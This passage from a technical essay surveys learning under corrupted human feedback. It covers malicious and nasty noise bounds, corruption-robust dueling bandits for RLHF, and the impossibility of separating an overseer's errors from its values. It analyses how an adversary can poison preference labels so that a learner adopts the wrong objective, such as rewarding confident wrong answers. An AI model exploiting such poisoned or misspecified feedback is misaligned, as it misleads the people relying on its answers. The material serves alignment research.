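Kearns and Li define error for deterministic rules and say that all their results also hold for rules that toss coins, but that claim is wrong for this theorem. At a corruption rate of ε/(1 + ε), a rule that tosses a coin on the contested questions has an error of ε/2, well within the target, whichever objective is intended.

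*Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) shows that learners of this sort can at best halve the lowest error possible for a deterministic rule, which is η/(1 − η). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could reach half only with more examples than there are possible questions. With a practical number, they reached six sevenths of the deterministic error, and they left open whether a learner could do better.

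### The smallest possible errors

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, April 2026) settled the question, along with the corresponding questions for nasty and label-only noise. The table gives the smallest error a learner can guarantee when η is 10%.

| Type of corruption | Deterministic rule | Rule that may toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | half of that, 5.6% |
| Nasty, question frequencies unknown | 2η = 20% | 1.5η = 15% |
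| Nasty, question frequencies known | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |
| Label-only | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |

In the worst case, no learner can achieve a lower error than the right-hand column shows, and Blanc's algorithms come as close to it as desired with a practical number of examples. That number grows in proportion to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the candidate objectives are. More data beyond that would not reduce the error further.

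The 20% in the label-only row comes from the h/2 argument, which Bshouty and colleagues used to prove a limit for nasty noise. They take two objectives that disagree on a single question, which makes up a share 2η of all judgments. An adversary can make the labels for that question follow each objective half the time, because this changes only a share η of judgments whichever objective is the intended one. A deterministic rule has to give one answer to the question, so under one of the objectives it is wrong on the full 2η.

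The running example has the same numbers, with h = 20% and η = 10%, but the two objectives disagree on 20 kinds of question. A deterministic learner can therefore give the confident answer on 10 of them and the hesitant answer on the other 10. It then loses 10 points per 100 questions under either objective, the same as a learner that tosses coins. Blanc proves that, in general, a learner can turn a coin-tossing rule into a deterministic one with about the same error, unless a single question makes up a large share of the total.

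The 15% figure for nasty noise relies on a second trick. Take 1,000 questions, of which 99 are about tax, 100 are about medicine, and the other 801 are each about a different rare topic. Suppose the right answer on one topic gives no clue to the right answer on another. The adversary replaces all 100 medical questions with 99 mislabeled tax questions and one mislabeled medical question.

The learner now sees 198 judgments about tax, split evenly, and one judgment on each of 802 apparently rare topics. One of those 802 labels is false, but the learner can't tell which. Distrusting them all would be much worse than trusting them all, so it trusts them. On real questions, it then gets about half the tax questions wrong (5% of the total) and every medical question wrong (another 10%). A larger sample with the same proportions would mislead it just as badly.

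A learner given the true frequency of each topic could detect that medicine had nearly vanished from the data. The frequencies need not be exact. Blanc shows that a clean, unlabeled sample of questions is enough to lower the achievable error from 15% to 10%. A developer worried about planted feedback could use a trustworthy log of users' questions as that sample, even if nobody has judged the answers.

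A developer also needs to know which kind of adversary to expect, because Blanc proves that no single algorithm achieves both the 5.6% for malicious noise and the 10% for label-only corruption. The best algorithm against malicious noise guarantees 15% against label-only corruption, which is still better than the 20% of a deterministic rule.

These figures ignore computing time, though Blanc's algorithms for three of the four rows are fast if the learner can quickly find the best-fitting candidate. The remaining row is nasty noise with known question frequencies, where speed can matter greatly. For any ratio, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a learning problem in which fast algorithms tolerate that many times more malicious noise than nasty noise. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions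 are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Blanc measures error against the uncorrupted target. If the aim were only to predict the corrupted labels, fitting them as closely as possible would give the best possible error, about η. A developer who tests a reward model on further judgments from the same overseer is measuring error against corrupted labels. When the contested judgments split evenly, accuracy and confidence each predict 90% of the overseer's judgments, so the test cannot show which one the model has learned.

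### Why no threshold is universal

The amount of corruption a learner can withstand depends on how far apart the candidate objectives are. For two candidates that disagree on a share h of questions, the thresholds are:

| Disagreement share h | Label-only corruption that creates a tie (h/2) | Malicious noise that creates a tie (h/(1 + h)) | Label-only corruption that mimics the rival exactly (h) |
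|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 16.7% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Corrupting 5% of the feedback is harmless if the only plausible rival objective disagrees with the intended one on 20% of questions, but it is more than enough to make the two indistinguishable if they disagree on 2%. Acting on such a close rival usually does little harm, since it affects only 2% of answers, unless those answers matter much more than the rest. If a wrong answer on the contested 2% did fifty times the usual harm, confusing the two objectives would do as much harm as an ordinary wrong answer on every question.

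The thresholds also assume that the adversary can aim. Random errors are far easier to withstand. If a candidate is truly wrong on a share R of questions, Diochnos shows that it conflicts with a share

η + R(1 − 2η)

of the noisy labels. Better candidates therefore have fewer conflicts at any noise rate below one half. In the running example with 40% random errors, accuracy conflicts with 40% of judgments and confidence with 44%. That is four times the corruption that makes the objectives inseparable when an adversary aims it, but a learner can still find the right one by collecting enough judgments.

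The number of judgments that is enough, according to a bound that Diochnos takes from earlier work by Angluin and Laird, is

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where N is the number of candidates and δ the permitted chance of failure. With two candidates, ε = 0.2 and δ = 5%, about 340 judgments are enough when 10% are wrong at random, and about 5,500 when 40% are.

The error rate can vary from question to question, as in Massart noise, provided it stays below some level under one half, so some questions can be harder for people than others. The right answer still gets a majority on every question, so the intended objective still has the fewest conflicts. Diochnos also considers an adversary who can change only labels, and only a randomly selected set of them. The adversary can choose whether to lie each time, but in a large sample, honest judgments still outnumber its lies on any question that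 comes up often. Learning from its labels takes no more data than learning from random errors.

Those few hundred judgments are enough only if the wrong 10% are spread over all 100 kinds of question. An annotator who is wrong on half the judgments about the 20 contested kinds and right about everything else is also wrong 10% of the time, but the developer can't learn the objective from any number of this annotator's judgments without knowing more about how the errors arise.

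### Why one half is special

The fraction of questions on which two objectives disagree, h, is at most 1, so neither tie threshold in the table exceeds one half. Once half the feedback is corrupt, the adversary can therefore hide the difference between any two objectives. It makes its half of the judgments follow the rival objective as faithfully as the honest half follows the intended one. The record is then the same whichever of the two objectives is intended.

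When more than half of the judgments are corrupt, they form a majority as consistent as honest feedback would be. Suppose that three of five annotators always favour the confident answer and the other two always favour the accurate one. A developer who looks for the largest group in agreement will pick the three and mistake the two accurate annotators for the source of the errors. Both groups are internally consistent, so consistency cannot identify the honest one. Without outside information, a learner can at most narrow the possibilities to a short list that includes the intended objective, which is called list-decodable learning.

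Random errors also make the objective unrecoverable at a rate of one half, where, as Kearns and Li point out, the labels are essentially coin tosses. The bound above rises from 5,500 judgments at a 40% error rate to about 22,000 at 45% and 550,000 at 49%. Reversing labels that are usually wrong does not help against an adversary, because it can always corrupt fewer labels than it is allowed to and keep them evenly split.

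An honest majority does not guarantee success either. With nasty noise and unknown question frequencies, Blanc's limit of 1.5η reaches 50% error when a third of the feedback is corrupt, and a learner could do as well by tossing a coin for every answer.

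## What corrupted feedback costs a learner that keeps learning

With a fixed dataset, the question is whether the data contain enough information to recover the objective. But many systems keep learning while people use them. They answer, receive a judgment, update and answer again. Each mistake adds to such a learner's loss, but the learner can choose what to try next, and uncorrupted feedback can later correct a bad start. The question then is how much it loses over K rounds, and how that loss grows with the amount of corruption.

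### Two ways to count corruption

Shi and colleagues measure corruption in probabilities. In each round k, every source of feedback compares the learner's answer with one from a fixed reference policy. Let p*_k be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's answer, and p_k the probability that the actual source does. The corruption budget ω limits the total gap over all rounds:

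Σ |p_k − p*_k| ≤ ω.

The limit applies to each source separately and must hold whatever the learner does. Regret is measured in the same units as the limit. A regret of 50 means that, on average, an ideal judge would prefer the learner's answers to the reference answers 50 fewer times than it would prefer the best policy's answers to them.

Other theorists count flipped labels, and the two measures can differ widely. If someone flips each of 10,000 labels with probability 10%, about 1,000 will be false. On comparisons that an honest judge would decide 80 to 20, the flips lower the 80% to 74%, a gap of 0.06 per round, so ω is 600. On comparisons that an honest judge would split evenly, the same flips don't change the probabilities, so ω is zero. A tilt of only one percentage point per round brings ω to 100 over 10,000 rounds, without producing a label that anyone could identify as false.

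If accuracy is intended and the overseer always picks the confident answer, the gap is 1 on every contested question. If a fifth of the questions are contested, the overseer uses a budget ω of 0.2K over K rounds, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds.

### Why a loss of order ω is unavoidable

Shi and colleagues prove their lower bound with two actions and two worlds. Suppose the actions are confident and hesitant phrasing. In the accuracy world, an ideal judge would prefer a hesitant answer to the reference with probability ½ + Δ, and a confident answer to the reference with probability ½. In the confidence world, these probabilities are swapped. The gap Δ is the smaller of ω/K and ¼.

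In both worlds, the actual overseer decides every comparison with a fair coin toss. The coin's odds are correct for the worse phrasing and off by Δ for the better one, so over K rounds the errors add up to at most KΔ, which is within the budget.

The feedback is now the same in both worlds. Whichever phrasing the learner uses in a round loses Δ in one of them, so by the two-world bound its regret is at least KΔ/2 in one of the worlds. With K = 10,000 and ω = 500, Δ is 0.05 and this lower bound is 250. Once ω passes K/4, the bound stays at K/8.

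A learner that always used the worse phrasing would lose the full 500 without receiving any corrupted feedback, because the coin is wrong only about the better phrasing. Correct feedback on the answers a learner gave is therefore no evidence that the overseer would have judged the alternatives correctly.

### The same cost, concentrated or spread thin

Corruption budgets come from research on bandits, which are problems where a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) had click fraud and fake reviews in mind. Their budget C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward in that round. In one example, two actions differ in value by 1, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can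 only guess in those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

With C = 500, the loss is 250, the same as in the example with the two phrasings. But in the bandit example, the learner sees uncorrupted rewards from round 501 and soon settles on the right action. With the two phrasings, it is still guessing in round 10,000, though it loses only 0.05 per wrong guess. We therefore can't tell from total regret whether a learner found the intended objective late or never found it.

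Lykouris and colleagues also proved a bound for learners whose regret on clean feedback grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Such a learner can try the apparently worse action only rarely. If an adversary makes the best action look bad early on, the learner will therefore hardly check it for a long stretch. For some corruption budgets C, this causes regret of order C.

*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (Ito, 2021) gives a loss from corruption that grows only with √C. This can't be the loss in true rewards, since the example with the masked actions forces a true loss of C/2. The √C rate is possible if regret is measured in corrupted rewards, because then a learner loses nothing while the two actions look identical. Someone training a learner on an overseer's judgments cares about the true rewards, so the loss that matters to them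 is the one that grows linearly with C.

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two actions and sees only which one the overseer prefers, as in RLHF. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, let an adversary see both actions and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it, up to C times in all. They prove that every algorithm has, in some instance, a regret of at least order

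(d√K + dC)/κ.

Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that maps reward differences to preference probabilities. Where the curve is flat, labels carry little information about reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, the slope is 0.25 when two answers have equal rewards and 0.045 when their rewards differ by 3.

The factor d means that corruption does more harm when there is more to learn. An adversary can save its flips for the rounds in which the learner tries the best option, so the learner may try each of the other options many times before the flips run out.

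### More overseers with the same bias

Even with perfect feedback, a learner needs time to detect small differences. If M sources each give one label per round, the learner has KM labels after K rounds. With K = 10,000 and M = 4, that makes 40,000 labels, and a difference in preference probability of about 1/√40,000, or 0.005, is hard to tell from noise. Missing it in every round costs 50, which is √(K/M). Combining this with the cost of corruption, Shi and colleagues obtain a lower bound of order

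max(√(K/M), ω).

The two terms are equal at ω = √(K/M). The table shows the bound for K = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Budget ω of each source | 1 source | 4 sources | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

With four sources, the crossover is at 50. At a budget of 500, increasing the number of sources from 4 to 100 does not lower the bound, because all 100 could be biased in the same direction. Extra sources help if they are less biased. For example, adding 12 unbiased sources to 4 that each have a budget of 500 reduces the average label's budget to at most 4 × 500/16 = 125.

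Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order d√(K/M) + dω when the learner knows how its actions change its surroundings. This matches the lower bound in K, M and ω, but not in d. If the learner must also learn what its actions do, the regret bound gains a term that grows with √K and does not shrink with M, because extra judges of the same behaviour add no observations of the environment.

The algorithm builds on a weighting method that Di and colleagues also use. A false label does the most harm when the comparison is unlike earlier ones, because there are few uncorrupted labels to offset it. Before each label arrives, the learner calculates its uncertainty about that comparison. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the learner reduces the label's weight in proportion. Each label can then move the estimate by at most a fixed amount, so C false labels can move it by at most C times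 that amount.

### When the worst outcomes matter most

Regret in these results concerns average performance. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) instead judges a policy by its average reward over the worst share α of outcomes, a measure called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). Suppose an answer scores 0 in a disaster and 1 otherwise. With α = 10%, a 2% chance of disaster gives a CVaR of 0.8 and a 3% chance gives 0.7. The corresponding average rewards are 0.98 and 0.97.

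For a learner that receives one comparison per round, with at most C flipped, Ni and Lai prove that regret is at most of order

(d/κ)√(K/α) + dC/(κα).

At α = 10%, the loss from ordinary noise is about 3.2 times what it would be for average reward, and the loss from corruption is 10 times what it would be. Each of the worst outcomes can count up to 1/α times, so a few false labels about rare disasters can do far more harm than the same number spread over ordinary answers. These figures come from an upper bound on the algorithm's loss, so a different algorithm might avoid the extra factor.

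### Treating all feedback as sound

A learner that ignores corruption can lose much more than ω. For example, a learner might try two phrasings 50 times each, then keep whichever won more comparisons with the reference. If an ideal judge would prefer the first to the reference 70% of the time and the second 50%, they should win about 35 and 25 times. Eleven false labels would reduce the first to 24 wins, so the learner would use the worse phrasing for the remaining 9,900 rounds and lose 1,980 points.

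Lykouris and colleagues describe the same weakness in standard bandit algorithms, which rely heavily on a short early phase. They instead run several copies of such an algorithm, using copy number ℓ with probability about 2^(−ℓ). If the adversary corrupts 500 rounds, the ninth copy, which runs in one round out of 512, is used in about one of them. The slower copies take longer to produce a result, but their results can override those of the faster ones. In this first version, corruption multiplied the regret. According to Di and colleagues, *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) changed this so that corruption adds to the regret instead.

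Shi and colleagues describe a less obvious failure in a naive learner that pools all labels, fits a model to them, and allows only for random noise when estimating the model's possible error. As labels accumulate, the learner becomes overconfident and may rule out the true preferences. It then keeps choosing actions that only the corrupted estimate favours. They give its worst-case regret as at least of order min(ω√K, K). With K = 10,000, a budget of 10 could then lead to regret of 1,000, when the unavoidable regret with four sources is about 50. At a budget of 100, the bound reaches 10,000, the maximum possible regret. The proof is less complete than the one for the lower bound of order ω, because its decisive step relies on earlier work on corrupted bandits instead of constructing the bad case. The result also applies only to this kind of learner.

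In simulations by Ni and Lai, a learner that assumed clean feedback sometimes had lower regret than robust learners, because it explored less. It ran for 6,000 rounds against an adversary who flipped labels. With 60 flips, the true reward stayed within the learner's range of plausible values in eight of ten trials, but with 80 flips, or 1.3% of the labels, it did so in none. So a learner can perform well for thousands of rounds even when its stated confidence can't be trusted.

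### Errors that fade over time

People may judge better as they gain experience. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) examines mathematically whether errors that fade do less harm. In round t, the overseer misjudges the difference in value between two actions by at most a constant times t^(ρ−1). The errors fade more slowly as ρ rises from 0 to 1, and at ρ = 1 they do not fade at all. The total error over T rounds (T is the K of the earlier formulas) can be of order T^ρ. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the error can be as large as 1 in the first round and 0.1 in round 10,000, and the total over those rounds can be of order 1,000.

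These errors are in value, not probability. In a Bradley-Terry model, a value error of 0.1 changes a preference probability by at most 0.025.

Cheng and colleagues state that every learner can still be forced into a regret of order d × max(√T, T^ρ), even if it knows ρ, where d is the number of coordinates that describe an action. Their proof starts with a learner that sees noisy rewards directly. In the one-coordinate case, the learner picks a number a between −β and β. Its true reward is θa − a²/2, where θ is either β or −β, so the best choice is a = θ. The overseer's error cancels the term θa, so the learner sees only −a²/2 plus noise and cannot find out the sign of θ. Its safest choice is a = 0, which loses β²/2 in every round.

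The error needed for this never exceeds β². Setting β² = T^(ρ−1) keeps it within the limit up to round T, and the total loss is T^ρ/2. With T = 10,000 and ρ = 0.75, the error is at most 0.1 in every round and the loss is 500. The adversary doesn't need the larger errors the limit allows early on. Shrinking the limit over time helps little because the small errors still allowed near the end can hide a difference of the same size, and the learner can incur that loss over many rounds. Cheng and colleagues then extend the bound from rewards to comparisons.

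The factor d is less secure. The proof sketch cancels one coordinate at a time, but the overseer's single error in each round has to hide all the coordinates at once. To keep that error small, the sketch restricts actions to a length of at most β. With 100 coordinates and a constant of 1, a learner that always picks the zero action then loses 9.5T^ρ, which is less than the claimed minimum of 25T^ρ. If the actions can be long enough to include the best one, hiding all the coordinates takes an error up to 100 times the permitted size. The argument therefore supports a loss of order T^ρ, but not one that grows in proportion to d.

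### Choosing a tolerance without knowing the budget

The weighting method needs a value for the budget before learning begins, which a developer rarely has. Shi and colleagues let the developer choose a tolerance instead. If the true ω is below the tolerance, the regret bound holds with the tolerance in place of ω. If it is above, the method guarantees only that regret is at most K.

With K = 10,000 and M = 4, a tolerance of 50 does not change the order of the bound, but it offers no protection if ω is 60. A tolerance of 500 covers both cases, but the guarantee is then of order 500 even when the feedback is clean.

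Lykouris and colleagues avoid this choice by running copies, since their method doesn't require knowing C. But their adversary must choose the corrupted rewards before seeing which action the learner takes. An annotator who reads an answer and then falsifies the label is a stronger adversary. Di and colleagues note that, against such an adversary, no algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean feedback can keep its average regret falling towards zero once corruption reaches order √K.

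Cheng and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their algorithm, which takes smaller steps to limit the effect of corruption. Its standard setting has clean regret of order √T and tolerates total corruption of up to about T^0.75. Raising the tolerance to T^0.85 increases the clean regret to order T^0.7. For T = 10,000, √T is 100 and T^0.7 is about 630.

### Whether the average loss vanishes

Over a long period, the size of ω matters less than how it grows. The table compares three patterns of corruption that each use a budget of 500 in the first 10,000 rounds.

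| Pattern | ω after 10,000 rounds | ω after 1,000,000 rounds | ω per round after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One episode, then honest feedback | 500 | 500 | 0.0005 |
| A gap of 0.375 × k^(−1/4) in round k | 500 | 15,800 | 0.016 |
| A constant gap of 0.05 | 500 | 50,000 | 0.05 |

A single bad episode adds a bounded amount of regret, so its effect on the average shrinks over later rounds. If errors fade over time, average regret can also fall to zero, though slowly. With a constant gap, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will fall to zero. For dueling bandits, *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives an algorithm whose average regret falls to zero whenever total corruption grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

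Guarantees for fixed datasets also depend on whether the corrupted share of the data shrinks as the dataset grows or stays constant. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that recovers the true reward as data accumulate, provided the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) allows a constant fraction η of the data to be corrupted. When the data cover only the most relevant behaviour, its guarantee leaves a gap of order √η that more data does not remove. At η = 1%, √η is 10%.

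The lasting harm from corrupted feedback depends on whether the errors hide or reverse the differences that matter, which ω does not measure. A budget that grows with K does not always do such harm. For example, random flips at a constant rate below one half use up a fixed amount of the budget per round, but they average out.

A developer also cannot always infer ω from the feedback. The fair coin tosses in the two-world proof would also occur in a third world where both phrasings are equally good and the overseer makes no errors, so the budget used is zero. Likewise, the record of an overseer who always picks the confident answer is equally consistent with ω = 0.2K and ω = 0.

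## Why feedback alone cannot separate an overseer's errors from its values

Different combinations of values and errors can explain the same feedback, so a developer who cannot tell how much of it is corrupt cannot infer both just by looking for the combination that fits best. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any behaviour is compatible with every possible set of values. They also argued that preferring simpler explanations does not lead to the right one.

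### Behaviour as a planner applied to a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. In their model, a reward function R scores how good each action is in each situation, from −1 to 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of a person's skill, biases and blunders. An observer sees the resulting policy, π = p(R). Any pair (p, R) that produces π is a decomposition of it.

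Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, and so outputs π for R.

The same proof works for corrupted feedback. The feedback distribution replaces the policy, and an error model, which turns an objective into a feedback distribution, replaces the planner. For any feedback distribution, there is an error model that gives that distribution whatever the objective is, so the feedback is compatible with every objective. In the running example, this error model describes an overseer who picks the confident answer whether they want accuracy, confidence, brevity or nothing at all.

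Ignoring one's own values completely may seem a contrived kind of error, but other kinds cause the same trouble. Suppose there is just one question, with a confident and a hesitant answer. The overseer can want either answer, and there are four possible error models:

| Error model | Choice if it wants the confident answer | Choice if it wants the hesitant answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks what it wants | Confident | Hesitant |
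| Picks the opposite of what it wants | Hesitant | Confident |
| Always picks the confident answer | Confident | Confident |
| Always picks the hesitant answer | Hesitant | Hesitant |

If the overseer picks the confident answer, four of the eight combinations remain, two for each objective. A learner that initially considered all eight equally likely would still consider the two objectives equally likely. Asking more questions increases the number of combinations but doesn't change the result, because every objective is compatible with the same number of error models.

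A learner makes progress only if it considers some error models likelier than others. If errors do not depend on the objective, the probability of the feedback F given an objective R is

P(F | R) = Σ P(F | R, e) P(e),

where the sum runs over all error models e. Suppose "picks what it wants" has a probability of 90% and the other three share the rest equally. Then an overseer who wants the confident answer is 14 times as likely to pick it as one who does not. If "always picks the confident answer" has the 90% instead, both overseers are equally likely to pick it. The same judgment can therefore be strong evidence or no evidence, depending on P(e), and the feedback does not supply P(e).

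### Why a complete record does not help

The theorem holds even with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so watching longer would teach it nothing. They contrast this with two milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which is harmless because the order of preferences also stays the same. Several reward functions can also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough environments resolves this ambiguity. Watching an irrational person in more environments may not resolve it, because some planner can account for whatever the person does there.

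Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates the problem with a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. He considers it an open problem to find a reasonable approximation of what the human wants, even given this table and unlimited computing power. An AI could imitate the human using the table alone, but to do better than the human, it must also know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and only an error model (a model of the human's mistakes) specifies that. Choosing the error model that best predicts the human's behaviour does not help, because perfect prediction leads to perfect imitation.

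*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that no data will ever change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. Scientists can often ignore the choice between such theories, because either one works if they only want predictions. But the choice between objectives matters to a learner even when they predict the same feedback, because the learner will act on one of them.

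### Three degenerate explanations and a reversed one

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three decompositions that anyone can construct from the behaviour without understanding the person at all. They call these degenerate:

- **Indifferent:** the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- **Perfectly rational:** the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
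- **Perfectly anti-rational:** the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

They also show how to reverse any decomposition. Given a planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel. Suppose an overseer wants accurate answers but picks confidently phrased wrong ones on 20 of the 100 kinds of question. The reversed overseer wants wrong answers, picks them on those 20 kinds, and mistakenly picks the right answer on the other 80.

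| Explanation | What the overseer wants | Kinds of question on which it errs | What a learner that accepts this explanation does | Regret per 100 questions if accuracy was the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | 0 | Anything | Anywhere from 0 to 100 |
| Perfectly rational | Confident answers | 0 | Always answers confidently | 20 |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Hesitant answers | 100 | Always answers hesitantly | 80 |
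| Falls for confidence | Accurate answers | 20 | Answers accurately | 0 |
| Falls for confidence, reversed | Wrong answers | 80 | Answers wrongly | 100 |

All five explanations fit the record perfectly. The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards relied on the same kind of reversal, and Armstrong and Mindermann carry over its conclusion that no policy can guarantee regret below half the worst possible. A learner needs a principle for choosing among the explanations, and an obvious candidate is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

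### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Occam's razor gets around many no-free-lunch theorems. To apply it here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any program for a compatible pair becomes a program for the behaviour if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A few extra instructions also turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the perfectly rational pair, these instructions amount to "give a point for whatever this program would do, then choose the action with the most points". The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. In a talk on the result, Armstrong says the simplest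 explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

To make "almost" precise, let c be the largest number of bits that these conversions can add to any pair in a given programming language. Suppose c is 100 and the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits. Converting that pair into a degenerate one adds at most 100 bits, so each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing a pair also changes its length by at most 100 bits, so the intended pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

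Whether the minus signs in the reversed pair make it slightly longer depends on how we write the objective. A program can count the correct statements in each answer and pick the answer with the most, or count the errors and pick the answer with the fewest, and the two versions are about the same length. But if we read the second version literally as a reward and a planner, it describes an overseer who wants errors but always picks the answer with the fewest.

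A smaller example shows why simplicity helps so little in telling whether a choice was an error. Suppose there are 100 kinds of question, and an overseer picks the accurate answer on all of them except number 37. It may want accuracy on every kind and make a mistake on number 37, or it may want accuracy on every kind except number 37 and make no mistakes. Singling out one kind of question in 100 takes the program log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, whether the exception is in the planner or the reward.

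For the overseer who always picks the confident answer, a preference for simpler explanations may even favour the wrong objective. "It wants confident answers and picks them" explains the whole record. The explanation that it wants accuracy must also specify the 20 of the 100 kinds on which the confident answer is wrong. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose those 20, so specifying them takes about 69 more bits. The standard way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, and a learner that does this would favour confidence by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁰. The factor is much smaller if the learner already knows which answers are accurate and can refer to that knowledge briefly. Even then, an overseer who wants accuracy but is misled by confidence takes longer to describe than one who wants confidence and gets it.

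### From theorem to conjecture

The proofs show only that the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair, which does not establish that Occam's razor picks the wrong explanation of human behaviour in general. If the intended pair were the simplest and each degenerate pair took 10 more bits, the learner would assign the intended pair 1,024 times the probability of any degenerate pair. The argument therefore also depends on the intended pair being considerably more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and support this with mostly qualitative arguments.

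They first point out that a realistic account of bias needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. An explanation that treats this as a bias must specify how strong it is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because they treat either none of a person's behaviour as error or all of it. But human behaviour is complex too, so even its shortest explanation will be long. If people work out what they want and then pursue it imperfectly, the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might contain the same two steps.

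A better argument is that the line between a preference and a bias depends on who draws it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. So a decomposition into preferences and biases contains information that the behaviour lacks. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* rests its whole case on this, concluding that nobody can deduce preferences and biases from behaviour alone. This is a good reason to think that most decompositions people would accept are longer than the simplest. If there were a million reasonable ones, singling one out would typically take about 20 extra bits. But the shortest decomposition of all could still be one of the million, and the argument does not rule out that it is the intended one.

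Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this indicative, though not a proof.

The choice of programming language also matters. A language could be designed so that the single digit 0 stands for the intended pair, which would make that pair the simplest by definition. The proofs assume a language in which short programs can do the conversions. Ordinary languages seem to meet this condition, since a short loop can find the action with the highest reward, but computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

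| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some planner connects any reward to any behaviour | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair | Proved for any language in which the conversions add at most c bits |
| The intended pair and its reverse are within c bits of each other | Proved under the same condition |
| In reasonable languages, c is small | Plausible, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition |
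| The intended pair is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair | Conjecture |

Other measures of simplicity are not obviously better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair remains among the simplest when running time counts as well as length. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs if planners can read the reward function's source code. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three degenerate pairs but allow mixtures of them, such as an overseer who acts on reflex for odd-numbered questions and wants whatever it picks on even-numbered ones.

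### Asking the overseer which judgments were mistakes

An obvious way out is to ask. Suppose the developer shows the confident overseer its 20 contested judgments and asks whether they were mistakes.

| The overseer's reply | If it values accuracy | If it values confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | Confident phrasing still misleads it | It is telling the truth |
| "Yes" | It has noticed its errors | It is saying what it thinks the developer wants to hear |

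Either reply is consistent with both objectives. The replies are themselves feedback, so a learner needs an error model for them too. Asking the overseer how far to trust its replies produces more feedback with the same problem. The theorem already covers all such replies, because a person's policy includes everything they would say about themselves.

People's judgments of their own choices also change with circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite evidence that question order affects what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. A developer who asks a question in two ways may get different answers and then have to decide which one to use.

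Asking people what they want can still be informative. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which principles of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those principles. Many revised their choices to fit the principles. In a shorter online experiment, mistakes were correlated with response times and measures of cognition, as we would expect if they were slips.

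We can conclude that the first choices were mistakes only if we assume that people's reconsidered choices are closer to what they want. This assumption is reasonable for lotteries, where people can see the conflict once someone points it out, but less so for the confident overseer, who may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer however long it thinks.

### Saying what the overseer would approve

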